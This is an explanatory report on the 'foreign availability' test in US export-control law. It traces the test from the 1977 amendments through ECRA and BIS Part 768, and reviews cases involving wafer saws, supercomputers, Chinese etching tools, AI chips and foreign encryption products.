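# Foreign availability as a test for export controls, from encryption to chipmaking tools and AI chips

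## The legal test and the terms it uses

In American export-control law, foreign availability means that a source outside the United States can supply buyers abroad with an item as good as one the US government restricts, in large enough quantities that the restriction no longer achieves its purpose. Since the 1970s Congress has told the executive branch, in varying words, to consider foreign availability before it stops American companies from selling.

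Suppose the US government bars an American firm from selling a machine to China, and a Japanese firm then sells China an equivalent one. The American firm loses the sale, and China still gets the machine. But a foreign substitute may be slower or less reliable, or its maker may have only a dozen to sell when the buyer wants a thousand. Most disputes about foreign availability concern how much worse or scarcer a substitute can be before the control becomes effective again.

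### Licences, lists and the goods in dispute

An export licence is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications, and of most commercial goods. BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, whose entries have codes such as 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished equipment and components; a B in that place stands for the equipment that makes or tests them. Each entry gives technical thresholds and one or more "reasons for control". An exporter then checks BIS's *Commerce Country Chart*, a grid of countries against reasons: national security, regional stability, missile technology, anti-terrorism and four others. A mark where the country and the reason meet generally means that the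 sale needs a licence. The reason for control also determines whether the foreign-availability procedure applies to an item.

Most of the argument over foreign availability has concerned three kinds of goods: encryption software, chipmaking tools and AI chips. Encryption software scrambles a message with a secret number called the key. The key's length in bits determines how many possible values an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each added bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key can take 65,536 times as many guesses. American controls in the 1990s depended largely on key length.

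An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H200 or the Ascend series from the Chinese company Huawei. US rules rate these chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 8,000. Makers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor in the same package to feed it data quickly.

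A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer features. Immersion DUV machines pass deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres through water. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres, and leading chipmakers use them for their most advanced chips.

### From the 1977 instruction to the 1985 amendments

*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, traces large-scale peacetime export controls to the Export Control Act of 1949. That year the United States and its European allies founded the Coordinating Committee, or COCOM, to align their restrictions on sales to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Foreign availability was a bigger worry when the United States controlled something its allies were free to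 sell than when the allies agreed on a restriction.

Congress addressed that case in the *Export Administration Amendments of 1977*. The amendments barred the President from imposing a national security control on goods that he determined to be available abroad without restriction, in significant quantities and in quality comparable to American goods. He could still keep the control if he had adequate evidence that its absence would harm national security, but he then had to open negotiations with the supplying governments to end the availability. That single paragraph of the statute already contains most of the later test, including the exception and the duty to negotiate.

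In the *Export Administration Act of 1979* (EAA), Congress extended the rule to controls imposed for foreign policy reasons and set up a procedure for national security controls. The Secretary of Commerce had to review foreign availability continuously. If the Secretary found that controlled countries could get an item in sufficient quantity and of sufficient quality to make the licence requirement ineffective, the Act provided that the Secretary "may not" continue to require a licence, unless the President intervened. A company whose application the department was about to refuse could raise foreign availability for its own sale, but it needed corroborating evidence. A technical advisory committee, a panel of industry and government experts assigned to a class of products, could also raise the issue. If a controlled country had diverted American goods to significant military use, the Secretary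 had to deny further exports contributing to that use, even if the buyer could get the goods elsewhere.

Congress revised the foreign availability rules in the *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985*, and some of the changes favored exporters. The Secretary now had to accept an applicant's written claims if reasonable evidence supported them and no reliable evidence contradicted them. Supporting evidence could include a foreign manufacturer's catalogue or an article in a reputable trade publication. The Act also set a time limit on presidential exceptions and established an Office of Foreign Availability in the Commerce Department.

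The amendments arguably made the quality test harder for exporters to meet. In the procedural sections, Congress replaced "sufficient quality" with "comparable quality". An inferior substitute might be sufficient for a military purpose without being comparable to the American product, so the older wording left more room to argue that a foreign item was good enough. The amendments also let the Secretary weigh cost, reliability, spare parts, maintenance, durability, scale of production and the quality of whatever the item itself produces. These factors are important for machine tools and lithography systems, which factories keep running for years with service contracts and replacement parts.

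The 1985 law also covered foreign policy controls. If six months of diplomacy failed to persuade other suppliers to cooperate, the Secretary had to consider foreign availability and, if it was found to exist, approve licence applications that were otherwise acceptable. Congress exempted some categories, including existing controls on crime-control equipment. The provision still went much further than the 1979 text, which made foreign availability one factor for the President to consider when imposing a foreign policy control.

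### Four criteria, all of them necessary

Part 768 of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) export regulations, *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, sets out the detailed test. BIS can recommend a positive finding only if the evidence satisfies all four criteria.

The item must be available-in-fact, meaning that the target country produces it or can obtain it from a third country. Past sales are good evidence, but BIS also considers advertisements, contracts, shipping documents, exhibits at trade fairs, and letters from foreign officials confirming that their government would not block a sale.

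The item must come from a non-US source, which the regulation defines as a person located outside the jurisdiction of the United States. Many foreign products contain American parts or use American designs. Part 768 directs claimants to supply what evidence they can on how much the foreign item depends on US technology and on the value of any controlled US components it contains.

Sufficient quantity is the amount that would make the control, or the refusal of a licence, ineffective in achieving its purpose. For a "controlled country", a category that includes China, BIS defines it more narrowly as the quantity that meets that country's military needs, so that American exports would make no significant contribution to its military potential. This definition does not include civilian demand. Evidence can include serial production, inventories, spare factory capacity, or a market analysis with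 monthly production rates and several years of sales. Some goods meet the criterion much more easily than others. Anyone with one copy of an encryption program can make a million more at almost no cost, but chip output depends on factory capacity and on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and each lithography machine has to be built individually.

To be of comparable quality, a foreign item must have the characteristics that the control list specifies for the American item, and the two must be alike in function, technological approach, performance thresholds, maintainability and service life. BIS's criteria also include "any other attribute relevant to the purpose for which the control was placed", which gives it considerable discretion. A foreign accelerator could meet the control list's performance threshold and still not be of comparable quality if BIS judged that poor reliability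 or weak connections between chips made it much less useful for the work that concerned the government.

Part 768 also contains a looser standard, "similar quality", which requires only that an item be "substantially alike" in such characteristics. This standard applies to a separate fast-track process for exports to non-controlled countries, so it does not cover sales to China.

### Who can ask, and what follows

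Any party may submit a claim at any time that an item should be decontrolled, meaning that its licence requirement should be removed. If BIS refuses a company a licence on national security grounds, the company has 90 days to ask for a review of that one sale. Technical advisory committees may certify that an item is available to controlled countries, and the Secretary may start an assessment without being asked.

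BIS accepts many kinds of evidence (catalogues, manuals, photographs, eyewitness statements, product samples, independent comparisons), but warns that one item is usually not enough and that each criterion normally calls for several kinds. BIS adds its own information, including intelligence and an analysis of the target country's military needs. A private claimant could hardly supply that analysis.

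The Secretary must decide a company's claim within four months of the start of the assessment and publish the result within five. The Secretary has 90 days to act on a committee's certification. Assessments that the Secretary starts have no statutory deadline. The time limits for outside claims begin only when BIS decides that it has enough evidence to open an assessment, so a claimant can wait some time before any deadline applies.

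After a positive finding, the Secretary can remove the national security control from the item, which also removes it from similar but less sophisticated items, or approve the licence in question for the quantities and countries in the application. BIS does not let a company use a series of individual approvals to deliver the quantity that would defeat the control.

The remaining possibility is a national security override, in which the President keeps the control even though the Secretary has found foreign availability. No one can appeal it. The override lasts six months, during which the US government must actively pursue negotiations with the source countries to end the availability. The President can extend it by up to twelve months, for a maximum of 18 in total, by certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress and determining that lifting the control would still harm national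 security. If the foreign supply still exists after that, the regulation requires BIS to drop the licence requirement.

This arrangement makes sense when the rival supplier is in an allied country. The United States can ask the Dutch or Japanese government to restrict a machine that American firms may not sell, and if it succeeds, the control works again. The arrangement makes little sense when the target country makes the item itself, although home production clearly counts as available-in-fact. For a Chinese-made chip, the United States would have to ask the Chinese government to cut off supply to its own country, so the drafters evidently had third-country suppliers in mind.

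### What survived the 2018 repeal

Fergusson and colleagues explain that after the EAA last expired in 2001, presidents kept its control system running under emergency powers. In 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which has no expiry date. ECRA repealed the EAA, including its sections on foreign availability, but kept three sections on sanctions for missile, chemical-weapons and multilateral-control violations.

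Two passages in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter (2019) took their place. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4811(6), is a statement of policy that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective, and that the government should use unilateral controls only to protect specific national security and foreign policy interests. The statement is advisory. It sets no test and gives an exporter nothing to file. It also covers only unilateral controls, so it is less relevant to a machine that the United States and its allies restrict together.

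Under the second passage, 4813(a)(6), the Secretary "shall" establish a process for assessing whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to a controlled one and available in sufficient quantities to render the control ineffective, "including a mechanism to address that disparity". The quality and quantity tests also appeared in the old law, but the final clause is new and rather obscure. Congress presumably meant the disparity between an American company that may not sell and a foreign company that may. The mechanism could be decontrol, a licence, or pressure on the foreign government, and the statute does not specify which. The passage also contains no deadline, no right to file, and no equivalent of the 1979 rule that the Secretary "may not" keep requiring a licence.

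ECRA's transition provisions kept existing regulations in force, including Part 768. In June 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still included the part, and its opening section cited sections 5(f) and 5(h) of the repealed Act as the basis for BIS's authority. The latest amendment listed there dates from 2007. The part's list of controlled countries includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have belonged to NATO since 2004, and it provides for up to four months of review by "the former COCOM regime". Though the rules are old, BIS used a foreign-availability assessment as recently as 2015 to ease controls on one type of etching tool.

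So the legal position is awkward. A detailed procedure exists without the statute that once gave it force, while the statute now in force demands a process and leaves nearly everything about it open. BIS could treat Part 768 as the process that ECRA requires. The fit would be poor, because ECRA's instruction covers any item controlled under the Act, whereas Part 768 applies only to the extent that BIS controls an item for national security purposes. (It also exempts encryption items that Executive Order 13026 moved to the Commerce list in 1996.)

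### Whether the procedure reaches AI chips and chipmaking tools

Advanced AI chips are controlled mainly for regional stability, not national security. The central licence requirements for entry 3A090, which covers the chips and their high-bandwidth memory, appear in the eCFR's *Regional stability* section, which opens by describing its controls as maintained "in support of U.S. foreign policy". The Commerce Control List entry for computers and components that contain such chips, 4A090, gives regional stability and anti-terrorism as its only reasons for control, and 3A090 follows the same pattern. BIS rewrote 3A090 with simplified performance paragraphs in October 2023 but left the chips under regional stability.

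This seems odd because, in the tool rule it published alongside the chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that it had imposed the original October 2022 controls, on chips and tools alike, to protect US national security interests by restricting China's military modernisation. An exporter could therefore argue that the chip controls serve "national security purposes", as Part 768 requires. The counterargument is that "national security" is a term of art here, with its own columns in the country chart, and that the chips are not in them. This looks stronger, since list entries and licence reviews depend on those labels. Some products, however, meet an older list entry with a national security reason attached and also exceed the AI-chip thresholds. They are controlled for both reasons, and Part 768 would reach them to the extent that the national security reason applies.

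By contrast, Part 768 now covers a range of chipmaking tools, so an American toolmaker could in principle file a claim. This is a side effect of changes BIS made to its controls. In October 2022 it put a group of tools in a new entry, 3B090. A year later it abolished that entry, moved the tools into the long-standing entries 3B001 and 3B002, added more, and placed national security controls on them for Macau and for the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. BIS said it used the older entries mainly because they would make compliance and enforcement easier around the world. It also expected the partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, COCOM's successor, to adopt matching controls in time.

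A toolmaker that proved every element of its case might gain little. Under Part 768, a positive finding removes the control "for national security reasons", and the Secretary approves a disputed licence only if there is no foreign policy reason to refuse it. The toolmaker would still face the regional stability requirement for China, which covers many of the same paragraphs of 3B001 and 3B002, including lithography equipment. Before the repeal, the 1985 provision on foreign policy controls offered a way round this obstacle, but Part 768 has no equivalent.

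### A legal procedure and a policy argument

Most people who invoke foreign availability today are therefore making a policy argument rather than invoking the procedure. They argue that a control will not work, or will hurt American companies more than it hurts China, because the buyer can buy elsewhere. Fergusson and colleagues put the point to Congress in that form, and an older Congressional Research Service report, *The Export Administration Act*, treats foreign availability as one of the continuing points of disagreement over export controls.

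A foreign availability argument can change a rule without a formal finding. When BIS took comments on its October 2022 controls, many companies and associations objected that unilateral restrictions would fail where foreign suppliers remained free to sell, and that customers would "design out" American products to escape the rules. BIS rejected the main objection, replying that ECRA allows the government to act before its partners agree when national security warrants it. But one commenter pointed out that equipment for depositing tungsten, a metal used inside chips, was sold outside the United States and that chipmakers had used the process for older chips for more than two decades. BIS redrafted that entry to specify more clearly which tungsten capabilities it covered. It also invited comments on any changes in foreign availability since the first rule. Commenters did not have to prove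 the four criteria for a formal finding, and BIS had no duty to act on their comments.

The policy argument and the legal test in Part 768 also measure different things. Lost sales and the long-run health of American firms are central to the policy argument. Under Part 768, a claimant may submit an estimate of the economic harm, but harm is not one of the criteria. The two differ most on quantity. Suppose, with invented figures, that China's armed forces need 50,000 accelerators, Chinese companies want two million, and domestic factories can make 200,000 of adequate quality. In a policy debate, most people would call that a severe shortage and a reason to think the control is working. But Part 768 counts only military needs, so by its definition the supply is four times what the test requires.

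BIS would probably dispute that reading. Its case for the chip and tool controls relies heavily on military-civil fusion, a Chinese strategy that, according to BIS, deliberately blurs the line between commercial and military programmes and lets the government demand help from companies. If BIS is right, China's military needs are well above the number of chips its armed forces buy in their own name.

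## What government assessments found, 1985 to 2015

The Commerce Department opened a small foreign availability division in 1983. In November 1985, on instructions from Congress, it upgraded the division to the Office of Foreign Availability. The office's main job was to find out whether the Soviet bloc could already buy goods that American companies needed a licence to sell. By May 1987 it had 19 staff and a yearly budget of about $1.2 million. Its analysts collected brochures and trade magazines, questioned manufacturers and users, visited foreign factories and trade fairs, and drew on intelligence reports.

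Most of what is publicly known about the office's early work comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988) reviews how long the assessments took, what evidence Commerce used and why so many cases stalled. Its figures are good evidence about the procedure, but because GAO did not judge whether the findings were correct, they are weak evidence of how much the Soviet bloc could buy.

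### Counting the cases

The office did two kinds of study. A "review" was an internal analysis for the regular revision of the control list. An "assessment" followed the full legal procedure and could lead directly to decontrol.

Foreign availability reviews were quick and often positive, but a positive finding did not by itself free an item for export. Mendelowitz, a GAO official, told a House subcommittee that 33 reviews had been completed by the end of February 1987 (*Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act*, 1987). They took three months on average, and 21 found foreign availability. In eight of the other twelve, Commerce could not tell either way. Eighteen of the 33 reviews dealt with items already on the control list, and eight of those were positive. Only two of these eight had led to decontrol, and the other six were waiting for the allies'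 decision in COCOM.

Assessments went much more slowly. By July 1987 Commerce had started 35 and published the results of nine:

| Result | Products |
|---|---|
| Decontrolled because of foreign availability | Automatic wafer saws; uncooled infrared laser detectors |
| No licence needed, once Commerce had clarified the existing rules | Floppy disks; two kinds of spectrometer |
| No foreign availability | Step-and-repeat mask alignment systems; Winchester disk drives; aerial film; digitally controlled office switching systems |

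The step-and-repeat systems were lithography equipment, which is at the centre of today's dispute with China. GAO did not record why the claim failed. It may have failed partly because Japan, whose companies were strong in that market, belonged to COCOM and restricted its own sales to the Soviet bloc.

The pace picked up towards the end of 1987. By early January 1988 Commerce had also decontrolled some ship propellers and published positive findings on three more products: wire bonders (machines that attach fine wires to chips), jig grinders (precision machine tools) and a herbicide.

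The National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel*, part of an influential 1987 report on export controls, gives a less flattering count of only three positive findings in 20 assessments over four years. It concludes that the programme had had "virtually no impact" on decontrol. That was a fair description of the results, but three out of 20 is misleading as a success rate because most companies were still waiting for an answer. According to Mendelowitz, Commerce had completed only five assessments by February 1987, and three of those were positive.

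Commerce also disputed GAO's count. It said that by October 1987 it had completed 67 studies, including 24 assessments for decontrol. The counts differed mostly because Commerce treated a case as complete when it left the Office of Foreign Availability, while GAO waited until the department had published a determination. GAO's definition is more useful to exporters, because an unpublished assessment did not let them ship anything.

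### The wafer saws

The first product that Commerce decontrolled for foreign availability was a saw for cutting silicon. Chip factories use one kind of saw to slice a crystal into thin wafers and another to cut a finished wafer into separate chips. Contemporary accounts differ on which kind this was. GAO called the machines "automatic wafer saws", the usual name for the second kind. Hirsch (1987), in *Export Control Policy*, described silicon wafering equipment, which suggests the first. The record of a House subcommittee's October 1986 hearing on the case, *Foreign availability* (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 1988), also uses the word "wafering" in its title.

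Commerce began its study in September 1984, reached a preliminary positive finding in June 1985, and sent the draft to the Defense Department on June 14. Defense replied with objections on January 28, 1986. Commerce then took more than five months to publish its determination, on July 8. A week later it dropped the licence requirement for sales within the non-communist world.

That left exports to the Soviet bloc, which the control was meant to restrict. The saws were on COCOM's list, and the State Department did not want the United States to remove them without its allies. Commerce and Defense took two months to agree on the cables instructing the American delegation to raise the matter. COCOM approved the change on December 9, and Commerce published the final decontrol on March 18, 1987, 30 months after the study began. Research took about nine months of that time, and arguing and processing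 took the rest.

Neither GAO's public account nor Hirsch's identifies the company that made the rival saw. Mendelowitz gave the subcommittee a detailed, classified chronology. Outsiders can establish when each department acted, but they cannot compare the foreign machine with the American one or see how many its maker could supply. Official assessments often have this weakness as public evidence, because the government can draw on proprietary and secret information that no private survey could obtain, and readers have to trust its conclusion.

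### Why cases took so long

Commerce had 90 days to act on a technical advisory committee's certification, and its own regulations set the same deadline for claims from companies and trade associations. It missed both deadlines by months. The nine completed assessments took 6 to 28 months, with an average of 16, and one unfinished case had been open for 47 months. Commerce had missed the deadline for all five certifications that the advisory committees had made by February 1987.

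Gathering evidence took the most time, typically seven months and in one case 28 months. The best evidence would be a foreign company's sales records, the origin and cost of its components, and an account of Soviet military needs. The foreign company and its Soviet customers had most of that information and little reason to share it with the US government. GAO read the files in seven cases and concluded that Commerce had probably used the best evidence it could realistically get.

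Commerce presumed that a foreign product met the criterion of non-US origin unless it found signs that the product contained controlled American parts. To check, it searched its licensing records, asked American manufacturers, and relied on its analysts' general knowledge. The regulations did not mention this presumption, though it made applicants' task considerably easier. Commerce had more trouble judging whether foreign products were available in sufficient quantity. It told GAO that this criterion had been "a difficult one to interpret", even though it had access to intelligence on Soviet needs.

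Comparing quality could be more straightforward if officials could see the machines. In an earlier case, in 1972, a Commerce technician visited a Swiss bearing manufacturer that had reportedly sold precision bearings and grinders to the Soviet Union. According to GAO, the technician watched American and Swiss grinders running side by side. Commerce approved the American sales on the ground that comparable foreign equipment was available. GAO thought this contradicted President Nixon's trade policy, which barred officials from considering foreign availability if an export would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware. Even a good comparison of the machines could leave open whether officials should have considered foreign availability.

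### The Defense Department's objections

The 1985 Act required Commerce to consult the Defense Department but did not require Defense to agree. GAO found that Commerce was nevertheless reluctant to publish over Defense's objections. Commerce denied this and said it needed time to consider Defense's evidence properly. GAO replied that the delays showed the reluctance, and pointed out that Commerce had asked Congress to clarify that it did not need other agencies' approval. The National Academies panel wrote that Defense had acquired "de facto veto authority".

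The pattern of cases supports the critics. Commerce officials told GAO that Defense often disputed positive findings and had never opposed a negative one. In July 1987, ten cases were still pending after Defense had responded, and Commerce's initial finding was positive in all ten. Five had reached that stage only recently, so they are weak evidence, but one had been there for more than three years and two others for more than two.

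GAO also found Defense's evidence in two disputed cases "generally inconclusive". It was mainly what Defense engineers knew and what technical consultants had told them. Two cases are too few to judge the department's work overall, and expert knowledge can be correct without being well documented. Still, companies seeking decontrol had to support their claims with evidence, while Defense could delay a case without presenting much.

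Part of the dispute was over Defense's request for copies of Commerce's source documents. Commerce said that Defense staff could come and read the files, but Defense said it did not have enough people to send. Commerce complained that Defense had never volunteered information and had refused specific requests. The Energy Department, by contrast, sent its own staff to copy a safe full of material on foreign computers.

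One of Defense's more serious arguments was that the United States had often fought hard to persuade its allies to restrict an item, and that a sudden request to decontrol it made them wonder about American motives. The department also argued that a country outside COCOM should not count as a foreign source if it had adopted similar export restrictions and the United States had rewarded it with easier licensing, because such a country had agreed not to supply the Soviet bloc.

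This was sensible as far as official policy went, but promises did not always stop sales. Hirsch recounts how two companies in COCOM countries, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg, illegally sold the Soviet Union technology that could help it build quieter submarines. The affair came to light in 1987 and strengthened the case for stricter enforcement. It also showed that a buyer could sometimes get an item that every relevant government had agreed to withhold. It is hard to say whether such smuggling should count as foreign availability, because counting it would mean lifting controls because they had been poorly enforced.

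Some disputes went to the President. Defense asked for a national security override in four cases, which took four months to consider. In three of them, involving jig grinders, wire bonders and 16-bit microcomputers, President Reagan declined to intervene, and on June 29, 1987, the National Security Advisor told Commerce to begin decontrol. Defense then asked the White House to reconsider and produced new information that it said disproved the finding on wire bonders. Commerce did not publish its finding on jig grinders until December.

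Companies had little incentive to use such a slow procedure, and through February 1987 they and their trade associations had submitted only three claims. Mendelowitz suggested several reasons, including the cost of proving a case and the risk of revealing business secrets. A more basic reason was that few exporters were trying to sell to the Soviet bloc, which accounted for only 3,867 of about 114,600 export licence applications in fiscal 1986. Most of the rest were for the non-communist world, where exporters' main complaint was the burden of licensing itself.

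The administration could remove a control quickly without a formal assessment. In January 1987 it lifted restrictions on sales of non-strategic oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, against the Defense Department's wishes. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige said the controls were no longer effective because similar products were widely available abroad. His reasoning was the same as that of the foreign availability test, but the administration did not apply the test's four criteria or wait years for a result.

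Congress responded to the delays by considering bills that, as GAO described them, would have given Commerce 120 or 180 days to decide an exporter's claim. If Commerce failed to publish a determination in time, the licence requirement would have lapsed. Defense opposed the idea because a missed deadline alone might make a strategic item exportable. The four-month limit now in Part 768 comes from that debate.

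### Computers that were hard to control

In the 1990s, the speed of high-performance computers increased so quickly that a control threshold could be out of date within a couple of years, and a product-by-product assessment would always have been late. The Clinton administration therefore tried to estimate in advance how powerful a computer would have to be for export controls to remain practical.

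Its main source was *Building on the Basics* (1995), a government-commissioned study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. They started from three premises: some military and intelligence work required high-performance computers, some countries of concern had the expertise to do that work, and the machines had features that made it possible to control them. They argued that the controls would lose their justification if any of these premises stopped being true.

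The study then looked for a sensible range for the threshold. The lower limit was the performance of the most powerful computers that governments could no longer realistically keep from a determined buyer. The estimate took into account a machine's size and price, the number already installed, and whether independent dealers sold it. A refrigerator-sized server sold through dealers in many countries is much harder to track than a room-sized supercomputer that the manufacturer installs itself. The study also considered scalability, because a customer might buy a small system legally and add processors later. The analysis included computers built in Russia, China and India.

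The authors then looked at military applications that needed more computing power than that lower limit, and at how much they needed. A useful threshold would be higher than the performance of uncontrollable machines but low enough to protect an important group of applications. If no such group needed more than the lower limit, the control would have nothing to protect.

They measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They estimated that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already widely available and uncontrollable in 1995, and that this level would reach about 7,000 by 1997. Under the rules that took effect in January 1996, exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence to civilian customers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India. The limit for military customers in those countries was 2,000. The civilian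 limit thus matched the level the authors expected to be uncontrollable a year or so later.

GAO criticised this decision in a September 1998 report, *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls*. It found that the study had too little empirical evidence for its conclusion that these computers were uncontrollable because they were available worldwide and resources to control them were short. The study also did not analyse how particular countries might use faster machines for military purposes, although its assignment had called for this. The second omission was more serious, because the government needed to know the security risks of relaxing controls as well as whether controls could still work.

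GAO then examined foreign supply itself and reached a very different result. American companies and their subsidiaries, which had to follow US controls, dominated the overseas market. Three Japanese manufacturers competed with them, but two of these told GAO they had made no sales to the group of countries that included China and Russia. Russia, China and India had built their own high-performance computers, but with limited capabilities. GAO concluded that those countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

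Both conclusions could be true. Goodman and colleagues asked whether a buyer could get a computer from anyone, including resellers of American machines. GAO asked whether a foreign supplier offered an equivalent, which is much closer to the legal test. A smuggled American server is a good reason to doubt that a control works, but it is not foreign availability, because the machine comes from a US source. Better US enforcement might stop some resale, but it cannot stop a Japanese company from selling a Japanese computer.

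GAO's evidence was limited because two Japanese companies' statements about past sales do not show what they would have offered if American firms had stayed out of the market for longer. The companies may have made no sales because of Japanese export controls, weak demand, or better or cheaper American machines. For a decision about the thresholds in 1996, though, GAO's survey of actual suppliers was stronger evidence of foreign availability than a forecast of how easily computers would spread.

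### The etching tools of 2014 and 2015

By 2014 the destination of concern was China. On July 16 of that year, SEMI, an association of companies that supply equipment and materials to chipmakers, submitted a claim to BIS that China already had its own source of a controlled machine, the anisotropic plasma dry etcher.

Etching removes material from a wafer to leave the pattern marked out by lithography. A dry etcher does this with plasma, an electrically charged gas, instead of a liquid. "Anisotropic" means it cuts mainly in one direction, usually straight down, so it can make narrow trenches without eating away their sides.

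The control applied to tools that met two technical conditions set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014). The tool had to be designed or optimised to produce critical dimensions (the smallest important features) of 65 nanometres or less. It also had to work evenly across the wafer, with a non-uniformity of no more than 10% at three standard deviations, ignoring at most the outer two millimetres. If the 10% refers to the width of a 65-nanometre feature, three standard deviations come to 6.5 nanometres, and with a normal distribution about 99.7% of such features would be between 58.5 and 71.5 nanometres wide.

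BIS decided that SEMI's evidence was enough to justify an assessment and announced the assessment on September 8. It gave the public 15 days to comment and asked for the names and models of Chinese tools, their manufacturers, production and export figures, test results, and any data on US imports of the tools. It also asked for estimates of the control's economic effect on US companies.

BIS officials then went to China, where they visited a producer whose equipment met the control parameters and a foundry (a factory that makes chips for other companies) that was using a Chinese-made etching tool. The foundry visit was particularly useful because a chipmaker that runs a tool in its own factory has to deal with breakdowns, maintenance and errors that may not show up when a manufacturer exhibits a prototype.

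The determination appeared in the Federal Register (2015), the government's official journal, in February, less than seven months after SEMI filed its claim. The Under Secretary who heads BIS found that the equipment met all four criteria: it was available in China, it came from a Chinese source, its quality was comparable, and there was enough of it to make the national security control ineffective.

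The public notice does not name the Chinese company, which is widely thought to be Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC) of Shanghai. It also includes no production figures, test results or estimate of China's military needs. The finding that China had a domestic source of the equipment is easy to accept without these details. The factory visits give some support to the finding on quality, but the notice includes no evidence for the finding on quantity. Because the regulation counts only military needs, a fairly small output might have been enough.

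The United States again had to consult its partners, because the control on etchers came from the Wassenaar Arrangement. BIS gave the State Department a proposal to remove etchers from the group's list, and Wassenaar members later removed them. The saws had followed a similar route through COCOM, but the reason for consulting allies was weaker for etchers, since China made them itself.

### The return of controls on etching tools

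The United States reimposed restrictions on etchers in two steps. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for a wide range of equipment, including otherwise lightly controlled tools, if the exporter knew it was going to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. A year later it added specific types of etcher to the control list. One was an anisotropic dry etcher with a pulsed radio-frequency power source, valves that could switch gases in less than 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements. Another could remove silicon-germanium much faster than the silicon beside it, a step in making the newest kinds of transistor.

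The 2015 and 2023 decisions concerned different machines, so the later one does not show that BIS thought it had been wrong in 2015. The old control began at 65 nanometres and had no upper limit on sophistication. A Chinese tool that met the threshold could therefore lead to decontrol of every American tool in the category, including much more advanced ones. The 2023 entry was much narrower and described features needed for more advanced production. BIS could accept that China had comparable etchers by the old measure and still believe that American companies had better ones worth withholding.

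The factory-based restriction is harder to reconcile with the earlier finding, because it could stop the sale of an ordinary etcher that a Chinese company might be able to replace. The rationale was that an advanced chip factory needs many kinds of equipment at once, so replacing one American tool does not help much if the factory still lacks another. A foreign availability assessment is poorly suited to judging a control on an entire production line because it examines one type of item at a time.

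The sequence also shows a drawback of decontrolling an open-ended category. Between the two sets of rules, American companies could sell advanced etchers to China with far fewer restrictions, and machines already installed remained there after the controls returned. But keeping the 2015 control would have kept a threshold that Chinese industry had already reached. BIS might have avoided both problems by raising the threshold instead of seeking to remove the whole entry. Commerce had told GAO in 1987 that decontrol often worked this way, with new rules that freed the less capable versions of a product and kept the rest under control.

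The etching case is a useful but limited precedent for judging whether Chinese tools and chips now pass the test. It shows that BIS has been willing to find foreign availability for a Chinese-made product within months, based on direct inspection. It does not establish that the same Chinese company could match a later American machine or keep producing without American parts. GAO found in the 1980s that Commerce presumed a product contained no controlled US components unless there was clear evidence otherwise. That presumption matters more now, because the October 2022 rules also restricted the supply of American parts to Chinese toolmakers. A machine that counts as available while its maker can import valves and power supplies may become scarce when those imports stop.

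## Surveys of foreign encryption products

To support the case against American encryption controls, the software industry compiled a catalogue of foreign encryption products, which by June 1999 listed 805 products from 35 countries. The products came with brochures and telephone numbers, and almost anyone could order one. This let opponents of the controls collect evidence without inspecting foreign companies, which they had no way to do. BIS officials had more access when they assessed Chinese etching tools, and visited a factory that was using one before the 2015 ruling.

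The catalogue's compilers hoped to persuade Congress, because the catalogue could not force a legal decision. Until late 1996 the State Department licensed most strong encryption as a munition, and it could consider foreign availability or ignore it, as *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) explained. Officials answered the catalogue with their own study, and much of the argument that followed was about whether the foreign products were any good.

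### How the industry built its catalogue

The Software Publishers Association, the main trade association for personal-computer software, commissioned the first survey in May 1993. Trusted Information Systems (TIS), a computer security company, worked on it with a professor at George Washington University. Neither the association nor the company was neutral. The president of TIS told a House subcommittee that export controls stopped the company from selling its secure e-mail program even to the British Ministry of Defence (Walker, 1993).

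The team looked for products that encrypted text, files or data communications, and left out voice and fax machines. It was most interested in products that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit algorithm that the US government had published in 1977. An algorithm, or method for scrambling a message, can be public as long as the key stays secret, so programmers in any country could write their own version of DES. American companies could generally export DES products only for financial uses or to foreign subsidiaries of US firms.

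To find products, the researchers read trade magazines and reference guides, asked the association's members and outside experts, and posted requests on the Internet. At least two people checked each piece of product literature, and the team telephoned companies when technical details were unclear. By October 12, 1993, it had found 264 foreign products from 21 countries, and 123 of them used DES. Britain had 86 and Germany 33.

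The team also ordered file-encryption programs from six companies in Britain, Denmark, Germany, Israel and Russia. All of them arrived within days. The deliveries were better evidence than a brochure, but they proved less than Walker suggested. The two German products came from distributors in Virginia and Connecticut, so buying them did not test German export licensing. The others showed that foreign companies could ship strong encryption to a customer in the United States. Walker thought they could ship it just as easily to any country that COCOM did not proscribe, but admitted this was conjecture. The legal test depends on what the target country can get, and nobody had tried to place an order from one.

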